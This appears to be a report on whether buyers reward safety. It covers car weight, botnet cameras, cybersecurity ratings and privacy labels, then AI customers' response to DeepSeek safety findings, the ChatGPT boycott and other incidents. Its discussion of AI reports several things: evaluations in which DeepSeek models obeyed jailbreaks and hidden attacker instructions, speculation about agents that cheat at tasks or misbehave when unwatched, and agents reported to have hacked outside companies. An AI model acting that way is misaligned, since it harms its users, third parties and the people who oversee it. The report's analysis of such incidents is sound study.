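Discussion had a large effect in the opposite direction. In the first 2022 experiment, participants chatted online for eight minutes about whether it was appropriate to trade the harmful product. The harmless product's share rose to between 87 and 96 percent in Switzerland and between 37 and 59 percent in China, depending on who took part and whether they already knew their roles. In a later experiment, discussion had no effect when participants could opt out of it, even though most joined in. A more recent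 experiment, *Public Discourse, Norm Adherence, and Socially Responsible Behavior* (Arregui Alegria, Gokmen and van Veldhuizen, 2025), found only a slight increase when both buyers and sellers took part. AI customers can ignore a debate about safety, so the experiment with optional discussion is probably the best guide to how they would behave.

Price matters too. Bartling told Le Goff, in *Sustainable Consumption*, that fewer people behave responsibly as it becomes more expensive.

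### Heavier cars

Car buyers are willing to pay for safety, but a heavy car protects its occupants partly by shifting danger onto other people. *Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) measured this danger using police reports of two-vehicle collisions in eight US states. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent. The later version (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) gives a range of 40 to 50 percent.

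The extra deaths seem to result from the difference in weight rather than from more dangerous driving by people who buy heavy vehicles. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, heavier pairs were no deadlier than lighter ones.

Anderson and Auffhammer describe the result as an arms race. One family can make itself safer by buying a heavier car, but if every family does the same, deaths may hardly change and everyone will have paid for a bigger car and more fuel.

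Crash-test ratings mostly leave out the effect of a car's weight. The frontal test simulates a collision with another car of the same weight, so a small car can earn the same rating as a large one even though it would fare much worse if the two collided. A rating that gave credit for weight would better reflect the buyer's own risk.

Duong and Scott simulated a safety rating that credits weight. They estimated that an extra 1,000 pounds gives a car's occupants about 1.9 times the protection that a safety award signifies. Since an award raises sales by about 11 percent, crediting the extra weight would raise demand for the heavier car by about 20 percent. Because a car's rating would depend on how it compared with others, buyers would choose cars 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds that the average car on the road gained. They put the cost of the additional deaths in other vehicles at about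 $213 million a year.

These figures are rough, partly because the 11 percent is imprecise. The calculation also assumes that an award lowers the risk of death in a collision by 0.018 percentage points, a tenth of the impossible reduction the paper reports elsewhere. With the larger reduction, demand would rise by only 2 percent. The smaller reduction is much more plausible, so the error is probably in the text, not the simulation.

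A rating can therefore become more accurate for buyers while increasing the danger to other people. A rating of AI models could have the same problem if it gave higher scores to models that carried out every instruction, because it would help fraudsters as well as ordinary users find the model most likely to comply.

### Cameras that attack strangers

In September 2016 an attacker used about 24,000 hijacked devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders, to flood a journalist's website with traffic. The site, KrebsOnSecurity, was offline for nearly four days (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). The devices belonged to a network built with Mirai, a program that searched the internet for devices still using their factory passwords and took them over. Mirai infected more than 600,000 devices.

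Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that the attack cost the devices' owners about $13.50 each in electricity and internet use. Most owners probably paid less, because few internet contracts charge for the extra traffic. The company that had been protecting the site for free estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Each million comes to about $42 per device, and the owners would have paid almost none of it.

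The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Security Economics of the Internet of Things* (Schneier on Security) that the market can't fix this because neither buyers nor sellers care. The owners had cheap cameras that still worked, and they didn't know the journalist. The sellers were already selling newer models. Adaros Boye, Kearney and Josephs, in *Collective responsibility and mutual coercion in IoT botnets*, agree that owners have little incentive to take even basic precautions, since the attacks aren't aimed at them.

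Schneier's argument is a little too strong. A stranger who can log in to a home camera can also watch through it, so owners have some reason to want a better password. A security rating that appealed to their concern for privacy could also protect other internet users, but only against weaknesses that threaten the owner too. An owner would gain little from a feature that only stopped the camera from attacking other people's websites.

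### Who would bear the harm from AI

Buyers have very different stakes in the various ways an AI system can fail:

| Harm | Who bears most of it | How much of it a self-interested buyer would pay to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The user, or the clients of a business that relies on them | Most, if someone notices the mistakes |
| Leaked data | The people the data describes, and the business that held it | Part |
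| Damage by agents | Usually the buyer, sometimes outsiders | Most of the damage to the buyer's own files and accounts |
| Misuse against strangers | The victims | Almost none |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Almost none |

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and that people can no longer stop them.

The line between harm to the buyer and harm to other people is rough. If an accountant relies on a wrong answer, the client may pay the penalty and the accountant may lose the client. An agent can harm only its owner, by deleting the owner's files, or harm others, by breaking into another company's computers. Some buyers also intend misuse themselves. Someone planning a fraud would pay extra for a model that doesn't refuse, so a published refusal rate could help them choose the least safe model.

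Alignment affects several rows of the table. An agent that cheats at its tasks may damage its owner's business, and the same tendency in a much more capable system could contribute to a loss of control. A customer who pays for an agent that doesn't cheat may therefore give everyone else some protection too, as would someone who buys a camera with a better password. But a developer could satisfy that customer by removing only the cheating that customers notice, because rare misbehaviour that happens when nobody is watching would affect few sales.

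### How much of the harm returns to the buyer

Liability, reputation and conscience can each make buyers take some account of harm to others.

According to Anderson and Auffhammer, the law does little to discourage people from buying dangerously heavy cars, even though it can make drivers pay for deaths they cause. Drivers are liable only if they are negligent, and few could afford to pay. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, while only 7 percent of American families had more than $1 million. Insurance could cover the rest, but in 44 states the minimum required coverage was $25,000 or less for each person injured, under half a percent of the value of a life. Serious injuries are much less expensive than deaths, so insurance may cover a significant part of their cost.

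The same limits would apply to AI. Liability could make a business pay much of the cost of a data leak it was responsible for, if victims could trace the leak and the business had the money. It would do far less about loss of control, because no company could pay for a catastrophe, even under strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence. Courts may also hold the developer responsible instead of the customer, which would give the developer a reason to make its model safer even if no customer read a rating.

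Harming others damages a buyer's reputation only if people can connect the harm with the buyer. The camera owners' reputations didn't suffer, because the public didn't know who they were. A bank whose agent broke into another company's systems could expect bad publicity, and it would probably pay something to avoid that.

In theory, conscience could give buyers the strongest reason to choose a safer system, even when the risk is a catastrophe. In the earlier example, one customer's switch was worth a hundredth of a cent to that customer and the same to each of the other 100 million people, or about $10,000 in total. A customer who gave strangers' losses a sixth of the weight of their own, as many Swiss buyers apparently did in the laboratory, should be willing to pay more than $1,600 a year for the safer system.

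Few people seem likely to reason this way. Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 American consumers how a change in their own consumption would affect total consumption. Thirty-eight percent expected the total to change by less than their own consumption did, and many of them said they were too small to matter. A buyer who believes that has no reason to pay for a safer product, however much they care about the victims.

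Another 54 percent thought total consumption would change by as much as their own did, which should make them more willing to pay. But the survey asked about goods such as fuel and meat, where each purchase does some harm. It is much harder to see what one chatbot subscription adds to the risk of losing control of AI.

Some of what conscientious buyers pay also goes to sellers as profit. In *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber gave buyers in a laboratory market more income. The buyers then chose less harmful products, though the effect was clear only when the increase was large. Sellers responded partly by raising their profit margins on those products. A developer with the best safety grade could likewise charge its most concerned customers more without making its model safer.

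## Do companies choose suppliers by cybersecurity ratings?

In late 2013 criminals stole the card details of more than 40 million customers of Target, an American retail chain. They entered its network using a login stolen from a small heating and air-conditioning supplier. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues, 2021) reports that banks spent more than $200 million replacing the cards, while Target paid $18.5 million to settle one lawsuit. Much of the harm fell on others, but Target suffered enough to give any company a selfish reason to check its suppliers' security.

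Few customers can inspect a supplier's network, so many pay a rating company to assess it from outside. These ratings are the closest precedent for businesses that buy AI, because professional buyers use them to help judge a technical risk.

### What a rater can see from outside

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard are two of the best-known raters. According to SecurityScorecard's *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings* (2020), raters collect data online, work out which company each internet address belongs to, interpret the data, and combine the results into a score.

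For example, a company can publish a list of the servers that may send email in its name, which helps other mail systems reject forgeries. Anyone can look up that list, so a rater can check that it exists and works. This check makes up 1 percent of a company's rating, according to Bitsight's *Ratings methodology* (2024).

Checks of this kind, on how well a company configures and updates its systems, make up 70.5 percent of the rating. Signs of infection, such as an office computer contacting a server that criminals control, make up 27 percent. Risky behaviour by employees, such as file sharing, makes up the other 2.5 percent, and a publicly disclosed breach lowers the rating further. Ratings run from 250 to 900, and the average company has about 700. SecurityScorecard gives letter grades and scores from 0 to 100, and says it rates more than 12 million organisations (SecurityScorecard, 2024).

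Bitsight does no intrusive testing, so it sees only what is visible from outside a company. It could not have known how Target's staff would respond to an attack. Target's own software raised alarms during the theft, but the security team did not act on them.

### Do low scores predict breaches?

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with its own clients' records in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, which covers 12,000 organisations from 2018 to 2021. The broker compared each organisation's rating at the start of a year with the number of attacks that led to an insurance claim or notification during that year.

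| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Incidents, compared with the best-rated group |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 times |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 times |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 times |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 times |
| 300 to 500 | 4.8 times |

The ratings came before the incidents, so this is evidence that they have some predictive value. But most badly rated companies had no incident. The average rate was 2.35 percent a year, and the best group's rate must have been lower, because every other group did worse. The worst group's rate was 4.8 times the best group's, so it was below 11.3 percent, and at least 88 percent of those companies had no reported attack in a given year.

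The overall rating was also only the fifth-best predictor. The best was how quickly a company installed security updates, but Bitsight gave other factors more weight. Buyers who looked only at the overall rating therefore missed some of the most useful information.

Bitsight supplied the ratings for this study, and Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity* describes Bitsight's agreement with Marsh McLennan to do joint research. Marsh McLennan did the analysis itself and did not show Bitsight its incident records. Academic work has also depended on the raters. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used Bitsight's data on nearly 37,000 organisations, and Jacobs worked for Bitsight.

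SecurityScorecard's evidence is weaker. The company says on one page that F-rated organisations are 13.8 times as likely to be breached as A-rated ones, but on another page it says 7.7 times. In a white paper on 2,228 breaches, SecurityScorecard adjusted the weights in its score to fit breaches that had already happened. It also averaged each company's scores around the estimated date of the breach, so some scores may reflect the attack itself. A fairer test would be to fix the weights first and then wait for new breaches.

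Such tests are possible in cybersecurity, though not yet for alignment, because attacks are fairly common and companies report them to insurers.

### Four ratings of one university

Keskin and colleagues asked ten raters to assess the University at Albany, their own employer. Four did so, and the others wanted payment first.

| Rater | Score | How the rater interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 out of 850 | High risk |
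| Bitsight | 540 to 570 out of 900 | Bottom 30 percent of education |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 out of 10 | Bottom 20 percent of education |
| ComplyScore | 80 out of 100 | B |

*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) cites this comparison as evidence of substantial disagreement between raters. The raters did disagree, but less than it appears from the numbers. Three of the four thought the university was doing badly. The exception was ComplyScore, whose outside scan is only one part of an assessment that normally includes an on-site investigation.

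The raters also disagreed on details. Bitsight marked the university down for out-of-date encryption certificates, while RiskRecon gave its web encryption 8.6 out of 10, above the industry average. A buyer that required a minimum score could have accepted or rejected the university depending on which rater it used, though one case isn't enough to tell how often raters disagree.

Some scores are wrong because the rater attributed a computer to the wrong company. *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay*, by the technology research firm Forrester, lists this among rated companies' most frequent complaints, along with the tedious process for disputing a score. Internet providers are particularly prone to this error because an infected computer on their network may belong to a customer. Their American trade association, USTelecom (2024), asked raters for models suited to the industry, and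 reports that Bitsight and SecurityScorecard took the industry's scores off their public websites.

### How buyers use the scores

Forrester's *Announcing The Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Platforms Landscape, Q4 2025* (2025) reports that 78 percent of enterprise risk professionals have adopted a cybersecurity ratings platform, and that purchasing departments and insurers often use the scores as a "due diligence stick".

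Companies use cybersecurity ratings alongside older ways of checking suppliers. Banks traditionally vet suppliers with questionnaires, long audits and site visits, according to WatersTechnology's *Robo-raters Help Banks Vet Vendors for Cyber Risk*. Questionnaires can cover things no outsider can see, but suppliers fill them in themselves. Audits are more reliable but much slower. Many American software companies pay for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on their security controls. A supplier can use the same report for many customers, but it contains no score, so buyers mostly ask whether the supplier has a report.

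Companies can use ratings to check every supplier every day. Keskin and colleagues cite a survey in which the average organisation had 471 outside parties with access to its sensitive data, far too many to visit. Hanad and colleagues also note that EU rules require banks and other financial companies to continuously monitor the risk from their technology suppliers. A contract can require a supplier to keep its rating above a certain level or fix problems by a deadline.

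Insurers may matter as much as customers. According to Marsh McLennan, insurers that use Bitsight's data write more than half of the world's cyber insurance premiums. If an insurer charges a supplier more for a low rating, the supplier has a reason to improve even if its customers never check the rating.

### Has a low score cost anyone a contract?

Cybersecurity ratings have probably influenced which suppliers companies choose, but good causal evidence is missing. No published study seems to have measured how many contracts a supplier loses when its score falls.

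The available surveys are only loosely related to the question. CU Times (2019) describes one in which 79 percent of security decision-makers said customers and partners had become more demanding about cybersecurity reporting. *Are B2B Data Breaches Concerning* surveyed 606 business buyers and found that those who felt more exposed by a supplier's data breach were more inclined to switch. But the study measured intentions, and many of these buyers might have stayed because replacing a supplier can take months. A breach is also much more alarming than a low cybersecurity rating.

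Bitsight's April 2023 change to its formula could provide better evidence, because it presumably moved some companies' ratings even though their security was the same. A researcher could check whether the companies that lost points then won fewer contracts, much as others did with car safety awards and Morningstar's stars. This would be difficult because contracts between companies are usually private.

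### Security labels for consumers

People who buy a camera or router for their home have no security department to assess it, so some governments offer cybersecurity labels. Singapore launched a label with four levels in 2020, and 870 products had it by February 2026, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. Finland, Germany, South Korea, Britain and Japan have agreements with Singapore to recognise each other's labels. These agreements make a label more valuable to manufacturers, but they don't show that shoppers look for one.

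Singapore requires every home router on sale to reach Level 1, rather than relying on shoppers to choose secure ones. The minimum will rise to Level 2 by the end of 2027. The ministry's reason is partly that criminals use hijacked routers to attack other people, a harm that owners have little reason to pay to prevent. The label is voluntary for other products, though MDDI has said it is considering whether to require it for cameras.

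The American equivalent, the US Cyber Trust Mark, is voluntary. According to Neenan (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused it in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the company it had picked to run the programme, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China. UL Solutions withdrew that December. In April 2026 the FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance as the replacement, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), but the FCC and the alliance still had to settle how the programme would work.

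One international poll asked people how much more they would pay for a $1,000 product if it had a government security certificate. Their answers are hypothetical but seem somewhat informative, because iPhone users reacted more strongly to privacy labels in countries where people said they would pay more.

### Apple's privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data an app collects, in a standard label on its App Store page. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) compared the iPhone and Android versions of 7,692 apps, because only iPhone users saw the labels.

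Bian and colleagues found that, among apps that published a label, downloads of the iPhone version fell by an average of about 14 percent relative to the Android version. Revenue fell by about 15 percent. For example, suppose both versions of an app had 1,000 downloads a week before the label appeared, and afterwards the iPhone version had 900 and the Android version 1,050. The iPhone version would have lost about 14 percent relative to the Android version (0.90/1.05 = 0.86).

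Downloads fell by 11.7 percent across all the apps, including those that never published a label, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 20 percent. The pattern still makes sense, because apps that tracked users across other companies' apps and websites lost downloads, while apps that did not had no significant fall. The most popular apps lost less, perhaps because they are harder to replace.

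Another change by Apple may explain part of the fall. From April 2021, iPhone apps had to ask permission before tracking people, which made it harder to aim advertisements at likely users. The study's data run until August 2021, so the apps that relied most on tracking could have lost downloads in that period even if nobody read a label. But downloads started falling as soon as an app's label appeared, and many labels appeared before April. *App Privacy Label Disclosure and Demand* (2022), another study of iPhone apps, also found that disclosing the collection of sensitive data reduced demand. The labels therefore probably put some people off, though perhaps not as many as 14 percent.

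Popular apps can keep growing despite an unfavorable privacy label. Meta's social network Threads drew criticism at launch for its long list of collected data, but 9to5Mac's *Do an app's privacy labels influence your decision to download it* (2025) reports that this had virtually no effect on its growth. The article also notes that developers fill in the labels themselves. A developer who underreports data collection may therefore keep customers whom an honest competitor loses.

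### Weighing a score or setting a minimum

A buyer can treat a rating as one consideration among several, or it can refuse to deal with any supplier rated below a certain level. The second approach is a purchase gate, a rule that bars a buyer or its staff from choosing products below a set standard.

Suppose a poorly rated supplier has a 6 percent chance of a serious breach each year and a well-rated one has a 2 percent chance. One breach in ten spreads to the customer and costs it $1 million. Compared with the well-rated supplier, the poorly rated one adds $4,000 a year in expected losses (0.04 × 0.1 × $1 million). If it is $10,000 cheaper, a buyer who weighs price against risk will choose it, but a buyer who requires a minimum rating will still reject it.

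A supplier also gains more from improving its security when the buyer requires a minimum rating. The improvement is then worth the whole contract, rather than the $4,000 a year in higher prices it would bring from a buyer who weighs the risk.

Organisations have good reasons to prefer gates. The department that wants a product is rarely the one that deals with a breach, and a fixed rule lets the security team reject the product without putting a price on the risk. The rule is also quick to apply to hundreds of suppliers, and it protects decision-makers, who can tell a regulator or an insurer that the supplier met the standard. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies set a minimum score, but governments do set minimum standards. Singapore's router rule is a national gate, and The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027*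 (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure and their auditors must also reach the top tier of a separate security certificate.

Minimum requirements give suppliers no reason to exceed them, just as few refrigerators were much more efficient than Energy Star required. They can also exclude a supplier that has already fixed its problems, since an infection can lower a Bitsight rating for up to 180 days. And a company can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable. When criminals broke into Target's systems, the company complied with the legal and industry standards of the time.

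## What have AI customers done when safety findings were public?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Over the next 18 months, three organisations published bad safety results for the company. DeepSeek's usage in that period is a rough test of whether customers avoid an AI developer with a poor safety record.

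### DeepSeek before and after each finding

DeepSeek was popular before outsiders had published much about its safety. Daily visits to its website rose from 88,200 on 9 November 2024 to 8.2 million on 25 January 2025, more than Google's Gemini, according to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. Its app then reached first place in Apple's App Store.

On 31 January, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. OpenAI's o1 failed to block 26 percent of them and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36 percent, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But readers pointed out in the comments that GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had done little better than R1, so the test was little help to someone choosing between the two chatbots.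 Other commenters saw the lack of refusals as an advantage.

DeepSeek's lead among apps faded within about a week. Appfigures, an app-data company, blamed controversies and unstable servers in *ChatGPT's Revenue Thrives in the Face of Free Opposition from DeepSeek* (2025). OpenAI had also just released a new model. *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports that among American businesses tracked by Ramp, a spending platform, the share paying DeepSeek reached 0.3 percent in January 2025 and then fell to 0.1 percent.

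Cisco's findings probably explain little of this decline. *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China’s ChatGPT Rival* (Appfigures, 2025) reports that 37 percent of the app's negative reviews mentioned censorship or privacy. Many unhappy users complained that R1 refused too much, the opposite of the problem Cisco had found. Downloads later fell in China too, by 72 percent in one quarter of 2025 (Tech Edition, 2025), as users moved to rivals such as ByteDance's Doubao. An American company's safety tests are unlikely to have caused that.

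The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published more detailed results on 30 September 2025. When its testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents running on that model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

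The same announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. It also quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Customers who saw the evaluation as part of a trade dispute may have discounted its findings, even if the tests were sound.

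Usage of Chinese models grew much faster after CAISI's evaluation. Some of the best figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send work to many competing models. It counts usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and developers charge for. The table shows how much of American companies' usage there went to Chinese models, based on CNBC figures that Human Progress quotes and on Bloomberg's estimate for July in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*:

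| Period | Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens | Safety results for DeepSeek in that period |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | Cisco, January |
| Year before 8 February 2026 | 11% | Cisco's follow-up period, then CAISI, September |
| Weekly from 8 February 2026 | 30% to 46% | None of the three |
| July 2026 | About 60% | AI Safety Index |

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F in its July 2026 index. DeepSeek's models then handled nearly 20 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, up from about 9 percent in January, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In the week ending 22 November, its two most popular models alone handled 38 percent of the platform's tokens (80 trillion of 210 trillion).

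The F may still have had an effect. In the logit model, a rise in share from 20 to 38 percent adds about 0.9 to a product's log odds. If the F lowered DeepSeek's log odds by 0.1, its share would have reached about 41 percent without the grade. A loss of that size would be impossible to spot in the trend, because DeepSeek released new models in the same months. But any customers it lost over the grade were far fewer than those it gained for other reasons.

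OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market because it leaves out everything customers buy directly from developers or run on their own computers, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* points out. In late November, six of OpenRouter's nine most-used models were Chinese. They handled 111 trillion tokens a week, and the three American models handled 19 trillion. Yet American models remained strong in high-value work, and Chinese developers struggled to turn their traffic into revenue. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, and 0.1 percent paid DeepSeek.

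### Bans over data

Some governments and companies refused to use DeepSeek. Italy's data-protection authority ordered a block on the app on 30 January 2025, the day before Cisco published its results. Australia barred it from federal government devices a few days later, and South Korea's regulator had the company suspend new downloads for about two months.

These bans mostly concerned where the app sent people's data and who might read it. Microsoft told its employees not to use the app but offered R1 to customers through its own cloud service. That fits a worry about data going to China much better than a worry that R1 helps people who ask for something harmful.

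Political pressure has also reached companies that run Chinese models themselves. In 2026, two House committee chairmen asked Airbnb whether it had tested the security of the Chinese models it used, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. NPR reports that many companies avoid publicising their use of such models because the subject is politically sensitive. Those companies see a risk to their reputation, but they can reduce it either by keeping quiet or by choosing another model.

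### What the adopters gained

Price seems to have mattered most. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable (Fortune, 2026). Lindy, a San Francisco startup whose AI assistants manage email and calendars, had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. It moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that this was "a very, very simple business decision" and made its AI ten times cheaper.

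The price per token can exaggerate the saving, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish a task. CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. NPR also interviewed the head of a software startup who stayed with American models because his team could lose weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. He and Crivello made opposite decisions, but both gave cost and quality as their reasons.

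Consumers are sensitive to price too. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 92.7 percent of DeepSeek users were on the free version. Across all the chatbots, more than half of paying users said they would switch to a competitor, downgrade, or stop using AI after a moderate price increase.

Open-weight models also attract companies because they can download and adapt them while keeping their data on their own computers. The equipment may cost about $30,000, according to an analyst interviewed in *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026). Others pay an American company to host the model. Airbnb's chief executive said its use of Alibaba's Qwen model gave Chinese companies no access to its data (Bloomberg, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

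Hosting a model at home or with an American company can therefore remove much of the data risk that adopters talk about, but it does not make the model itself safer. A model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions when hosted in China will also follow them in California unless someone adds protection. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* notes that users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

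Lindy's assistants work with email, where an attacker can hide instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages and stole login details. The DeepSeek models CAISI tested were older than the one Lindy chose, and Lindy may have added its own safeguards. But hijacking can hurt the buyer directly, so even a selfish buyer has a reason to check for it.

Some firms did not take even the simpler precaution of keeping their data away from DeepSeek. Shen reports that DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending software vendors in June 2026 because more firms were paying it directly. Ramp's economist took this to mean that these firms were sending data to servers in China instead of hosting the models themselves.

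### The ChatGPT boycott

Many consumers switched AI products in February 2026, after a dispute about how the US military could use AI. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost its contract on 27 February. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

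The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent, according to estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store.

The 295 percent increase means that about four times as many people deleted the app that day as the day before. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT lost most of its users. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, a 295 percent increase would raise that to about four in 1,000. Sensor Tower did not publish the normal rate, so the actual share could be higher or lower.

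Daily use of ChatGPT in the US fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday. But use was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier, so part of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip.

Claude had also been climbing before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude entered the top ten after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's figures imply that it had fallen out of the top 20 by 22 February. Its US downloads then rose 37 percent on the day Anthropic lost the contract and another 51 percent the next day, so the dispute almost certainly brought in many new users.

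Many of the customers who switched to Claude seem to have stayed for at least a few months. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the US chatbot app market rose from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent. But Claude's share of chatbot referrals to other websites, which more than doubled in March to 2.91 percent, fell to 2.66 percent in April, according to TechRadar (2026).

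ChatGPT was already losing market share at a similar rate before the boycott. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year before the boycott, or about 2 percentage points a month. From January to April 2026, it lost about 2.4 points a month. Uninstalls in April were still 132 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), but the app also had more users. By June it had reached a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*.

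*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that Claude's surge is a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may fit together better than critics thought. This view has some support, because Anthropic refused a customer's demand on principle and other customers rewarded it, even though most of them had no personal stake in how the Pentagon used AI.

But they were responding to the news, not to a safety rating. No organisation had changed OpenAI's grade that weekend, and the C+ it received from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 had not led users to leave in comparable numbers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump, so politics may have mattered more than safety to some users.

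The news was also much easier to act on than a safety grade. It involved two familiar companies, and one had apparently refused what the other accepted. People shared instructions for deleting ChatGPT and moving to Claude, which they could do in minutes. The difference in safety was harder to judge, because OpenAI said its agreement included the same main limits that Anthropic had demanded.

A developer cannot rely on revenue from such publicity to pay for ordinary safety work. Few people will hear that a company spent six months making its agents less likely to cheat, and there may be no news about a rival at the time that would lead customers to switch.

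### Grok's images and the hacking agents

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. This mostly harmed the people pictured, not the customers who made the images.

The scandal's effect on Grok's customer numbers is unclear. Evans (2026) wrote in June that demand for Grok was so low that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was renting out its data centres to competitors. But low demand does not show that customers left because of the scandal. Evans also cites a report in which two former employees estimated that more than half of Grok's consumer use was for generating pornography. If that is right, the loose safeguards that drove some people away may have attracted others.

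In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked outside companies. These two developers had the best overall safety grades, so worried customers could not switch to a better-rated one. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers charged less but had worse grades.

Chinese models gained on OpenRouter afterwards, but they had led American models there since about the start of May. In the second week of September, Chinese models handled 61 trillion tokens and American models 22 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Price had been drawing companies to Chinese models for months, so these figures cannot show how many customers left because of the hacking.

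### What business buyers say

In a 2024 survey, the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked businesses why they change AI models. Forty-six percent cited "security and safety considerations", 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent new capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024). The percentages total more than 100, so many respondents must have given more than one reason.

A year later, Menlo Ventures (2025) concluded from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers that performance drove their choices. Only 11 percent, or about 17 people, had switched to another developer in the previous year. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same developer, and 23 percent had not switched. The firm did not publish the same list of reasons as in 2024, so the two surveys don't show that buyers came to care less about safety.

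The category "security and safety" may also have mostly meant data security. A company can worry that a supplier will leak its customers' records without asking whether the model would cheat at a task. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 100 large companies, some preferred models with private parameters partly for data security. Neither firm reported alignment as a separate reason.

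Both investment firms also have a financial stake in the results. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, found that Anthropic led the business market with 32 percent of usage, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI. Wang and colleagues work for a16z, which invests in OpenAI, and found that 78 percent of large companies used OpenAI's models and 44 percent used Anthropic's. Both findings could be right, because Menlo estimated shares of usage among startups and large companies, while Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of large companies that used each developer's models at all.

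A safety rating may change which models a business uses without making it switch developers. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent of large companies were using or testing at least three model families. If one model got a bad score, such a company could move its riskiest work to another and keep using the low-scoring model for everything else because it was cheaper. This change would not show up in a survey that covered only switches between developers.

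### No study of the safety indexes

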